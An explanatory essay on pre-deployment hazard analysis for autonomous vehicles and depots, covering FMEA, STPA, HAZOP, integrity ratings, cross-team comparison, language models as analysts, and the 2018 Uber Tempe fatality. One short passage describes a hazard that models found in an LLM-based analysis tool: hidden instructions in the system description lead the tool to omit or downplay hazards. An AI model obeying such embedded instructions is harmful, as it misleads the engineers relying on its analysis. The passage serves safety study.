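# Hazard analysis before deployment for autonomous systems, and its limits when the unexpected happens

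## How a hazard analysis made before deployment works

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a machine could cause harm, along with their causes and consequences. Engineers carry one out for cars, aircraft, chemical plants and robots, usually at design time, before the machine enters service, using what they know by then. The analysis produces a list of hazards, each with a countermeasure and often an estimate of how frequently the hazard will arise and how frequently the countermeasure will fail. A driver or pilot on board can handle some of what the analysts left out. An autonomous vehicle has no driver or pilot, so its safety depends more on the list.

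A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as a van that fails to keep its distance from people on foot. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses a nuclear plant to distinguish a hazard from the system's surroundings. Engineers cannot control the wind, and may not control where the nearest city lies, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. A barrier is a countermeasure that stops an event from leading to a worse one, such as a fence, a speed limiter or an automatic emergency brake. Risk is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains with every barrier in place. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers can reduce the residual risk of a vehicle in open traffic but never eliminate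 it, because they cannot foresee every situation the vehicle will meet. Engineers therefore have to show that the residual risk is acceptable.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions a system is designed for, such as road types, speeds and weather. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument holds only within the ODD. A human operator can keep a machine within those conditions; a pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Koopman and Widen point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a driverless vehicle has to keep itself within its ODD, and has to respond safely when events push it outside at short notice.

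### Four ways of searching

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists each component or function, writes down how it could fail, and traces each failure upward to its effect on the vehicle. The US military developed the method in 1949, and Ford later adapted it for cars. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, sets out the worksheet in seven steps: functions, failure modes, effects with a severity for each, causes, the likelihood of each cause, the existing design controls, and the likelihood that those controls will catch the failure. The team completed only the first four steps because, as is common early in a project, there was no finished design to provide data for the rest.

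Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works down to its causes. The analyst puts the unwanted event, such as a van striking a worker, at the top of the tree and writes below it what would have to happen for it to occur. The analyst then does the same for each of those causes, stopping at ones that nobody can usefully break down further. Logic gates join the levels. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur together, such as the depot's cameras and the van's own radar both missing the worker. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent, their probabilities multiply through an AND gate and, when they are small, roughly add through an OR gate. The tree also shows which single faults can cause the accident on their own.

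Chemical engineers devised the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1970s. A team from several disciplines applies a fixed set of guide words to each element of a design. These are short phrases that describe ways of deviating from what the designer intended. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018) gives the textbook example of a valve, where the team applies "too much" to the parameter "flow" and asks what happens. The guide words force the team to consider combinations that nobody would have thought to raise, but the team has to think unaided of any deviation that no guide word describes.

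Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, object that conventional methods treat hazards as the result of failed components, such as a stuck valve or a short circuit. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, does not make that assumption. Its analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. They check each command for the four ways it can be unsafe, which Thomas (2020) lists in *STPA Introduction*: its absence causes a hazard; its presence causes a hazard; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon. For a van's brake command, the first case is obvious, but the others are easier to miss, such as a brake that engages correctly but releases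 while a worker is still in front of the bumper. Finally, the analysts work out why a controller might behave in any of these ways.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the need for such a method with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its unfolding legs produced false signals in the touchdown sensors. Engineers expected this noise, but it was not in the software requirements, and the software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. No part had broken, so an analyst who examined how each component could fail might have missed the problem.

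### One analysis from start to finish

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) analyses a parcel depot in which delivery vans drive themselves between the drop-off lane, the washing bay, the chargers and the loading dock. Laser scanners and cameras cover the whole floor and feed a central computer, which sends each van a path ten times a second. Each van also has its own short-range radar and camera and can brake by itself for an obstacle. Workers can press emergency-stop buttons on the site.

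The analysis lists what each part of this system must do and applies four guide words to every requirement: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. It identifies eight hazards. The van could lose its obstacle detection, lose its brakes, or accelerate unintentionally. The radio link could drop out or deliver paths late. The depot's sensors could stop detecting anything, or its computer could mispredict and send a wrong path. The emergency stop could be unavailable when someone needs it.

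All eight lead to the same event, a collision with a pedestrian. Leveson and Thomas would call them causes of one hazard, and they warn that an analyst who writes "brake failure" at this stage can easily overlook less obvious causes later. The depot list omits steering failures, although the computer steers the vans, and collisions with the human-driven service vehicles that share the yard. A longer set of guide words might have helped identify steering failures. Brewer and colleagues used seven for their lane-keeping system: the depot's four plus "incorrect direction", "not requested" and "locked function".

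Analysts then rate each hazardous situation. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its part on hazard analysis, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), expressly excludes the systems' nominal performance. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that behave dangerously with nothing broken. Under ISO 26262, analysts assign each situation a class for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that the victim may well not survive. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely a situation is to arise in which the malfunction would matter. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well the people involved could still avoid the harm, with C3 meaning "difficult or impossible".

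The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the engineering has to be. The levels run from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. Below A is QM, "quality management", for which ordinary good practice is enough. The standard gives the results in a table of 36 cells, but they can also be found by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A zero in any class also gives QM.

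Each class contains a claim about the surroundings, which is easiest to see when analysts write down their reasons. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017), whose procedure the depot study also used, gives these reasons line by line. It covers a driverless truck that shields road workers on the hard shoulder of German motorways at no more than 12 km/h. In one line, the truck fails to stop while a person stands between it and a broken-down car. Severity is S2, because the analysts expect severe but not fatal injuries at that speed. Exposure is E2, because obstacles turn up on the hard shoulder about once a week and a car stopping in exactly that gap is rarer. Controllability is C1, because the person can step aside. The sum is 5, which gives a rating of QM. If the person were instead kneeling to change a tyre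 with their back to the truck, controllability would become C3, and the sum would rise to 7 and the rating to A, even though the truck had not changed. In another line, an unexpected stop on the open road gets S2 on the assumption that the drivers behind wear seat belts and brake by instinct.

Little of this rests on data. Stolte and colleagues say that investigation backed a few of the exposure classes, such as the rate of emergency stops, while severity and controllability came only from the participating experts' judgment. Exposure also depends on how finely the analyst divides up scenes. Bagschik and colleagues, working on the same truck, note that a very detailed scene is less probable than a broad one, so it gets a lower exposure class and therefore a lower integrity level. They chose coarse categories partly for that reason.

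The depot analysis rated hazards for two speed ranges, under 10 mph and 10 to 25 mph, and for sites with and without restrictions on people's access to the driving area. It derived six safety goals from the results.

| Safety goal in the depot | Slow, access restricted | Fast, access restricted | Fast, access open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles by itself | QM | QM | B |
| Brakes achieve a full stop | QM | QM | B |
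| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C |
| Radio link stays robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that an operator can start with slow vans in a restricted yard at modest engineering cost, and should put off the faster and more open arrangements until it has validated the hardware and software for them. This plan is sensible, but a good deal of the safety depends on a fence or a site rule, and on people continuing to respect it. The last two columns have the same vans, speeds and sensors and differ only in pedestrians' access, yet restricting that access lowers three goals from C to A, a difference of two points in the addition. Pandey and colleagues also rate only three of the four combinations of speed and site, leaving out slow vans among people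 who walk where they like. The recommended first phase would become that unrated combination if somebody left a gate open.

The paper does not give the individual classes, but some can be inferred from its table. Severity is S3 for the fast, open case, so a rating of C means that either exposure or controllability is one class below the maximum. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability for vehicles that need no driver, so they cautiously assumed C3 for all of them. The depot rating for obstacle detection and braking is lower still, at B, which the paper justifies on the grounds that the van's automatic emergency brake provides some controllability. This is hard to accept, because the emergency brake in this design acts on a signal from the obstacle detector and works through the brakes. It is therefore of little use if the detector or the brakes are lost,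 which are the events being assessed. ISO 26262 also excludes planned safety mechanisms from the rating, in a passage that Bagschik and colleagues quote, presumably for this sort of reason.

One of the numbers in the depot analysis is wrong. A van must stop if the radio link is silent for more than three seconds, on the grounds that a van at 15 mph covers 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its sensors. At 15 mph it actually covers 20 metres in three seconds, and reaches 10 metres in a second and a half. The analysis also describes depot speeds as up to 15 mph, but the van's fast mode allows 25 mph, at which it would cover more than 33 metres in three seconds. The van's own detector still works during those seconds, so the error does not necessarily make the design unsafe, but the safety margin is smaller than the analysis states. It is hard to know how common such errors are because,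 as Stolte and colleagues note, companies normally keep these analyses confidential. This one could be checked because it was published.

### Putting numbers on the barriers

Engineers in many industries use a bow-tie diagram, named for its shape, to estimate how many accidents to expect. Integrity levels don't provide that estimate because they are classes. The top event, the moment of losing control, is in the middle of the diagram. The threats, which are events that could cause it, are on the left, and the consequences that could follow are on the right. Barriers are drawn on the lines between them.

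Take an invented example from a yard like the depot. A worker steps into a van's lane twice an hour: that is the threat. Normally the central computer notices and slows the van, and this barrier fails 1% of the time. When it fails the van is bearing down on a person at full speed, which is the top event, and it happens 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 times an hour. One barrier is left, the van's own emergency brake, which fails 5% of the time. The collision rate is

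2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001 per hour,

or one collision in a thousand hours of operation. With several threats, the analyst makes the same multiplication along each line and adds up the results.

Suppose now that the brake pads wear and the emergency brake fails 20% of the time instead of 5%. The rate becomes 2 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.004 per hour, one collision in 250 hours. The yard has become four times as dangerous and the diagram on the office wall still reads 0.001, because nobody has changed the 5%. (Researchers have since built bow-ties whose probabilities change while the vehicle is driving.)

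The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If both depend on a clear view, and fog is what makes the central computer fail, then the emergency brake fails on the same occasions. The rate becomes 2 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.02, twenty times the original figure, even though each barrier on its own performs as the engineers said. Leveson and Thomas list independence among the assumptions of traditional analysis. They add that such calculations treat failures as random events with a stable frequency, and that software and people do not behave that way. A software flaw may cause no failures for a year and then cause one every time a certain situation comes up.

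A threat that is missing from the diagram adds nothing to the calculated rate, however often it occurs. Suppose workers also crouch behind parked vans five times an hour to pick up dropped parcels, where neither the ceiling cameras nor the radar can detect them. If the diagram leaves this out, the calculated rate stays at 0.001, and estimating the 1% and the 5% more carefully will not reveal the error.

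### What the analysis holds fixed

Once the engineers sign off this kind of analysis, four parts of it stay fixed: the hazards and the threats that lead to them; the barriers; the numbers, whether probabilities or classes such as E2; and the operating conditions, such as the depot's restricted access and top speed.

Fixing the lists of hazards and barriers before deployment has practical advantages. A reviewer can check every entry in a finite list, test engineers can write a test for each barrier, and a manager can give each barrier an owner. The depot analysis, for example, assigns braking and speed limiting to the vehicle and the emergency stop to the site. An authority can also certify a closed document, whereas it is unclear what certifying an open one would mean. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to seven to ten top-level hazards, because gaps are harder to notice in a long list. Limits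 are also needed to make the analysis possible to finish. Bagschik and colleagues used a database to generate every combination of road, weather, traffic and malfunction for their truck, but they had to describe weather as only "valid" or "invalid" to keep the number down, and they excluded every case with two simultaneous failures, in line with ISO 26262.

It is hard to know when the list of scenarios is long enough. Stolte and colleagues report one proposed rule, which is that the list is probably complete if experts challenge each entry and find no further scenario that calls for a new safety goal. The result depends at least as much on what the experts can imagine as on the vehicle, and Stolte and colleagues concede that expert knowledge alone may miss scenarios.

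The methods allow engineers to revise a hazard analysis as they learn more. Brewer and colleagues describe the FMEA worksheet as a living document to be updated throughout development, and Leveson and Thomas expect later steps of STPA to reveal new hazards. Koopman and Widen observe, however, that in practice the car industry presumes a vehicle safe once it enters series production, and treats a safety defect that appears later as the result of faulty development or manufacturing, which may lead to a recall. That view treats the analysis as complete at release and leaves out the possibility that the engineers did it well but still missed a hazard.

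*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), by Gansch and Adee of the car supplier Bosch, explains three kinds of uncertainty with an imaginary universe of two planets. An observer who has recorded the planets' positions many times can state the probability of finding one in a given region, but not where it is at this moment. This is aleatory uncertainty, chance variation within a model that may be perfectly correct. The observer also faces epistemic uncertainty, because probabilities estimated from a limited number of sightings differ somewhat from the true ones. The observer is aware of this gap, and each new sighting narrows it. Ontological uncertainty arises when the model lacks something that exists and its user does not know that anything is missing. In the example, an unknown third planet makes the other two move in ways that neither the record nor theory allows.

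All three kinds of uncertainty appear in the yard example. If the emergency brake fails 5% of the time, whether it works on the next occasion is a matter of chance. Uncertainty about the 5% figure is epistemic, and a few thousand test stops would greatly reduce it. The worker crouching behind the van, like the third planet, is something the model leaves out. Brake wear is harder to classify. The uncertainty is epistemic if the engineers know that the pads wear but not how fast, but if it never occurred to them that the failure rate could drift, their model is incomplete. Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between these two kinds is blurred, and suggest surprise as a rough guide to telling them apart.

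The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More testing of the brake improves the 5% figure but doesn't supply the missing line. Redundant sensors help against anticipated kinds of error, but Gansch and Adee doubt that anything built into the vehicle can do much about ontological uncertainty, since engineers can build in only what they know. They have more confidence in monitoring the system in service and correcting the model when it is wrong. Before release, the nearest substitute is to have someone else analyse the same system by another method and check which hazards appear on only one of the two lists.

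## What hazard analyses miss when they are compared with each other

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports this kind of check on a forward collision avoidance system. The system watches the road with radar and a camera, warns the driver of a likely crash, and brakes if the driver does not react. A doctoral student with at most five years' experience in the field had already analysed it with STPA. A test consultant with 20 years in industry then analysed it with FMEA, working from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. Neither analyst had a time limit, and both took about the same amount of time.

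STPA yielded 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 as shared, which leaves 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. But their table of matches shows 11 hazards that only STPA found, because two STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. The shared hazards therefore account for 13 entries on the FMEA list and 11 on the STPA list. On either count, each analyst missed roughly three in ten of the hazards the two found between them.

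Some of these gaps were large. Three hazards on the STPA list involve a car that brakes automatically for no reason, and nothing on the FMEA list matches them. The consultant scored each FMEA entry for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores. Three entries tied for the highest result, and two of those, both failures in switching between automatic and manual braking, had no match on the STPA list. The FMEA entry for an attacker who poses as one of the sensors had no match there either.

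Advocates of STPA expect it to find hazards that component-based methods overlook, as Diemert and Weber argue. The evidence from this comparison is mixed. Eight of the 11 hazards that only STPA found involved software, but so did five of the eight that only FMEA found, perhaps because the consultant used a variant of FMEA adapted to software. Two of the STPA-only hazards and none of the FMEA-only ones arose from interactions between components, though both methods found another three of this kind. Neither analyst found any hazards arising from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but that is not very convincing for a device that warns a driver, waits for a reaction and lets the driver override its braking.

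Sulaman and colleagues conclude that STPA and FMEA gave similar results and complemented each other. Other comparisons favour STPA more clearly. For example, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours it over functional hazard analysis, which starts from what a system is supposed to do. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA had made the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. Their own study had only one analyst per method, so nobody can tell whether a hazard is missing because of the method or the person.

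### Separating the method from the people

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tried to separate the two by rotating the methods. They divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots about other aircraft. Each session lasted up to two hours, and at the end the group agreed on one list of software safety requirements. The researchers counted these requirements instead of hazards.

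On average, STPA produced 44% of the requirements reported for a system, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call these figures recall, which normally means the share of all existing items that a search finds. But the figures add up to 100%, so no requirement can have been counted as found twice. They therefore measure how much each method produced, not how much all three missed. The range of requirements each method covered is more informative. The researchers sorted the requirements into types, such as a missing input or a wrong output, and the STPA lists covered 70% of the types that any group reported, compared with 63% for FMEA and 40% for fault trees. STPA took the longest, 116 minutes compared with 94 and 88 for the other two, but still produced the most requirements per minute. These results come from only nine lists by beginners, so they are modest evidence that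 the choice of method matters.

The people seem to matter at least as much. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) formed two teams to analyse a clinic service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One team spent two hours using SWIFT, a form of brainstorming guided by "what if" questions. The other spent six hours using a healthcare version of FMEA. Both had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

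The SWIFT team listed 61 risks and the FMEA team 72, and each team found fewer than half of the risks on the other's list. The teams also spread their risks differently across the steps of the process. The SWIFT team listed 16 risks for obtaining the patient list and 5 for the end of the appointment, while the FMEA team listed 8 and 12. The facilitators ran the SWIFT session first, so anything they carried over into the FMEA session would have made the lists more alike. The lists also overlapped little with what the clinic already knew from incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

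These teams differed in both method and membership. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe a case in which only the membership differed. Two hospital teams separately applied FMEA to the use of the same two antibiotics. Potts and colleagues, citing the same group's earlier work on whether FMEA is repeatable, report that two teams using it on one process described the process similarly but identified few of the same risks. A second team can therefore add a good deal even if it uses the same method.

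### Estimating what both teams missed

With two independent lists, analysts can also estimate how many hazards are on neither. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that team A finds 40 hazards in a parcel depot and team B finds 30, and that 24 are on both lists. Team A found 24 of team B's 30, or 80%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the hazards in the depot, A found about 80% of those as well, so the total is about 40 / 0.8 = 50. The usual formula does this in one step by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap:

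40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different hazards, so about 4 are missing from both lists.

For the collision avoidance system, the published counts give an estimate of 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards, of which the analysts found 30. The estimate depends on how one matches the lists. If each broad STPA hazard counts once, STPA has 22 hazards, FMEA has 19 and they share 11, which gives an estimate of 38. Sulaman and colleagues also left unmatched two entries that describe much the same event, a failure to activate the automatic brake and a missing brake signal. Pairing them lowers the estimate from 38 to about 35. Matching was also hard at the clinic, where two researchers who compared the lists independently agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa of 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They had to add a category for partial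 matches.

The clinic's figures suggest a much larger gap. If the FMEA team found fewer than half of the SWIFT team's risks, its 72 risks were probably fewer than half of all the risks. The total would then be above 144, which is more than the 133 entries on both lists combined, even counting duplicates. The estimate is rough because one entry on a list sometimes matched two on the other.

Estimates of this kind are usually too low, because hazards that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other. The calculation assumes that team B is as likely to find a hazard team A missed as any other. Suppose the depot has another 20 hazards that neither team could have thought of, because nobody on either team has worked a night shift there. The lists still have 40 and 30 entries with 24 shared, so the formula gives 50, but the real total is 70 and the teams have missed 24 hazards instead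 of 4. Even if each team had a one in ten chance of spotting each of the 20, the estimate would rise only to about 56.

High agreement between teams is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that audits HAZOPs, describes two teams that each missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios the other had found. This figure is the consultancy's own and covers only major scenarios, which are presumably easier to find than minor ones. The consultancy attributes most missed scenarios to teams that analyse a plant in continuous operation but not in other modes, such as start-up, a gap it says it finds in more than 80% of HAZOPs. Two teams that both leave out start-up will agree closely, and the formula will estimate that almost nothing is missing.

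The estimate can also be too high. If one analyst uses FMEA and focuses on components while another uses STPA and focuses on commands, their lists overlap less and the estimate rises. The same happens if two teams describe one hazard so differently that nobody matches the entries. Analysts can reduce these errors by giving both teams the same method and matching the lists carefully. Shared blind spots are harder to deal with, because both lists come from people with similar training and experience. Potts and colleagues accept that nobody can ever fully know the risks in a system, so they measured agreement between the teams rather than completeness.

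### Checking the lists against incidents

Incident records do not depend on what analysts could imagine. Shebl and colleagues compared their two teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were doses that staff had failed to give. This was the most common kind of incident in the reports, but neither team had thought of it. The incidents had happened before the teams met, so checking the hospitals' own database would have revealed the omission.

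The teams also expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Hospital staff do not report every mistake, so the teams' estimates may have been more accurate than this comparison suggests.

*Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods* applies a similar test to industry. It uses descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants, with another 18 from a databank. The evaluators judged which contributing causes an analyst would have identified with HAZOP, FMEA or two methods aimed at operators' mistakes and management failures. The methods would have caught a little over half of the causes, a total validity of 0.55.

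Even that is probably generous, because the evaluators judged what a HAZOP would have found when they already knew what had happened, rather than checking old HAZOP reports for the accidents. The US National Academies warn against hindsight bias in such assessments, since events seem more foreseeable afterwards than they did at the time. Incident records are also incomplete, because they contain only events that have already happened and that somebody reported. A new kind of driverless vehicle may have no incident record at all when engineers list its hazards.

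### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can produce another list within minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites a 2023 workshop paper by Diemert and Weber on whether such models can assist in hazard analysis, and 2025 work by Qi and colleagues on the more ambitious question of whether the models can automate a HAZOP without human intervention.

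*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which language models carry out STPA, and applies the tool to itself. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced the table of hazards, which the paper prints unedited. One hazard is that the description of the system under analysis contains hidden instructions, and the tool follows them and plays down or leaves out hazards. Another is that details from an earlier analysis leak into the current one and mix the hazards of two different systems. These hazards are specific and plausible, and a team of human analysts would hardly face the danger of hidden instructions. But the table doesn't show what the models left out. To find that, somebody else would have to analyse the same tool and compare the lists.

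Two other papers from 2026 test narrower skills. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) gave sensor readings to five models, which almost always noticed when one sensor exceeded its safety limit. In all 20 scenarios where several sensors were high at once but each was still under its limit, the models rarely or never gave a warning. Experts have yet to validate some of the benchmark's expected answers, and at least one of the models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The weakness is still worrying for hazard analysis, because human analysts also skip combinations, as Bagschik and colleagues did with double failures.

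*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with senior and specialist cybersecurity experts on 18 questions. The models' ratings broadly followed the experts' pattern but were consistently lower. If the same held for vehicles, a model that filled in the severity and exposure classes would tend to produce too low an integrity level.

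Neither test had the models list hazards, so the results don't show what share of a model's entries would be useful or wrong, or whether a model can find hazards that experts have missed. A better test would follow the design of Sulaman and colleagues, with an expert team and a model analysing the same machine from the same documents. It would also add judges who match the entries without knowing who wrote them.

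Comparing one model with another is a poor substitute, because models trained on much the same text probably overlook many of the same hazards. All five models in the sensor benchmark had the same weakness. Two such models could produce nearly identical lists, and the capture-recapture formula would then give a near-zero estimate of the hazards both had missed.

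## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the design did not provide for

A company can know about a hazard and still fail to design for it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest pedestrian crossing was 380 feet away. Uber trained its test operators to watch for people crossing away from pedestrian crossings, but its software did not predict a path across the road for them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

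### The last six seconds

The software was driving the car in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and had just started crossing from the median on the left. The sensors tracked her from then on.

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It used the label to assign the object a goal, such as travelling along a lane, and combined that goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it predicted that they would stay where they were.

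| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
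| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

None of these predictions had Herzberg crossing the road. The plan made 1.5 seconds before impact would have steered the car to the right, the direction she was walking, and 0.3 seconds later the car could no longer carry it out.

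At that point the software registered an emergency, which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* defines as a situation that requires braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking force that builds up faster than a set rate. Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking, so the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. If it could then still avoid a collision within its limits, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

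The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. Some early accounts differ. Fortune (2018), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, put the start of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and quoted the NTSB as saying that the system was not designed to alert the operator.

### How one gap cost four seconds

The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which slightly simplifies its own account. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

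In one passage the NTSB attributes the wrong labels to the absence of a crossing, but in its analysis it treats the labels, the discarded positions and the missing goal as three separate reasons for the wrong prediction. The second account is more plausible, because the labels came from the sensor data and the NTSB describes nothing that would make them depend on a crossing. If so, giving pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere would not have saved Herzberg by itself, because the software also assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes and that unknown objects would stay put, and it kept deleting the positions that showed her moving sideways.

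The wrong predictions left the car too little time to stop within its software's limits. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that a correct prediction even 2.5 seconds before impact would have been enough. The car was then about 46 metres from the point where it hit her, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding those limits. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away, and stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 0.85 g. That was above the software's limit, although police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road.

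Without the one-second suppression, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The software let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact.

Uber later changed each of these parts. The software now allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere, keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and brakes without the one-second delay, even when it can only soften the impact. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version and told the NTSB that this version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this test itself, and the newer software also contained other improvements, so the result doesn't show which change would have saved her.

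### The barriers that remained

Volvo had equipped the car with its own emergency braking system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and then brake. Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control. Uber and Volvo explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. These were real problems, but Uber had solved both by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash. It moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority. According to the NTSB, the software that replaced City Safety in 2018 was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions.

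Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

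This result may be somewhat generous. Volvo was assessing its own product, and it assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. A final speed below 10 mph also implies that City Safety slowed the car by more than 30 mph, but the NTSB gives 28 mph as the system's maximum reduction for a pedestrian. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results on a closed course, where a standard XC90 travelling at the speed of the Tempe car either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

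With City Safety off and the software's own braking restricted, the car depended on its operator. Uber required her to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Instead, she was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards where she had put it for 34% of the driving time. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The street was lit and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

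Other designs also rely on a person to catch the machine's errors, as Boeing relied on pilots when it certified the 737 MAX. That person's reliability is hard to quantify. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and worse when it rarely fails, an effect known as automation complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. If an analyst had estimated in her first week that she had a 5% chance of missing a hazard, that figure would probably have been too low by March, and improving the software would have made it even less accurate. Her chance of catching a hazard also depended on the software's last-second warning, which relied on the same predictions that had failed and so came too late to help her.

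Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people, Fortune (2019) reported. The NTSB counts the removal of the second person as the loss of a layer of protection. Someone working on a laptop might have missed Herzberg too, but the operator would have found it much harder to watch television with a colleague beside her.

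Uber also had evidence that operators broke the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using their phones and fired nine of them. It found these cases even though it did not often check the videos from inside its cars, and usually did so after someone had reported a problem. The investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed videos of this operator before the crash.

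### Whether Uber could have foreseen it
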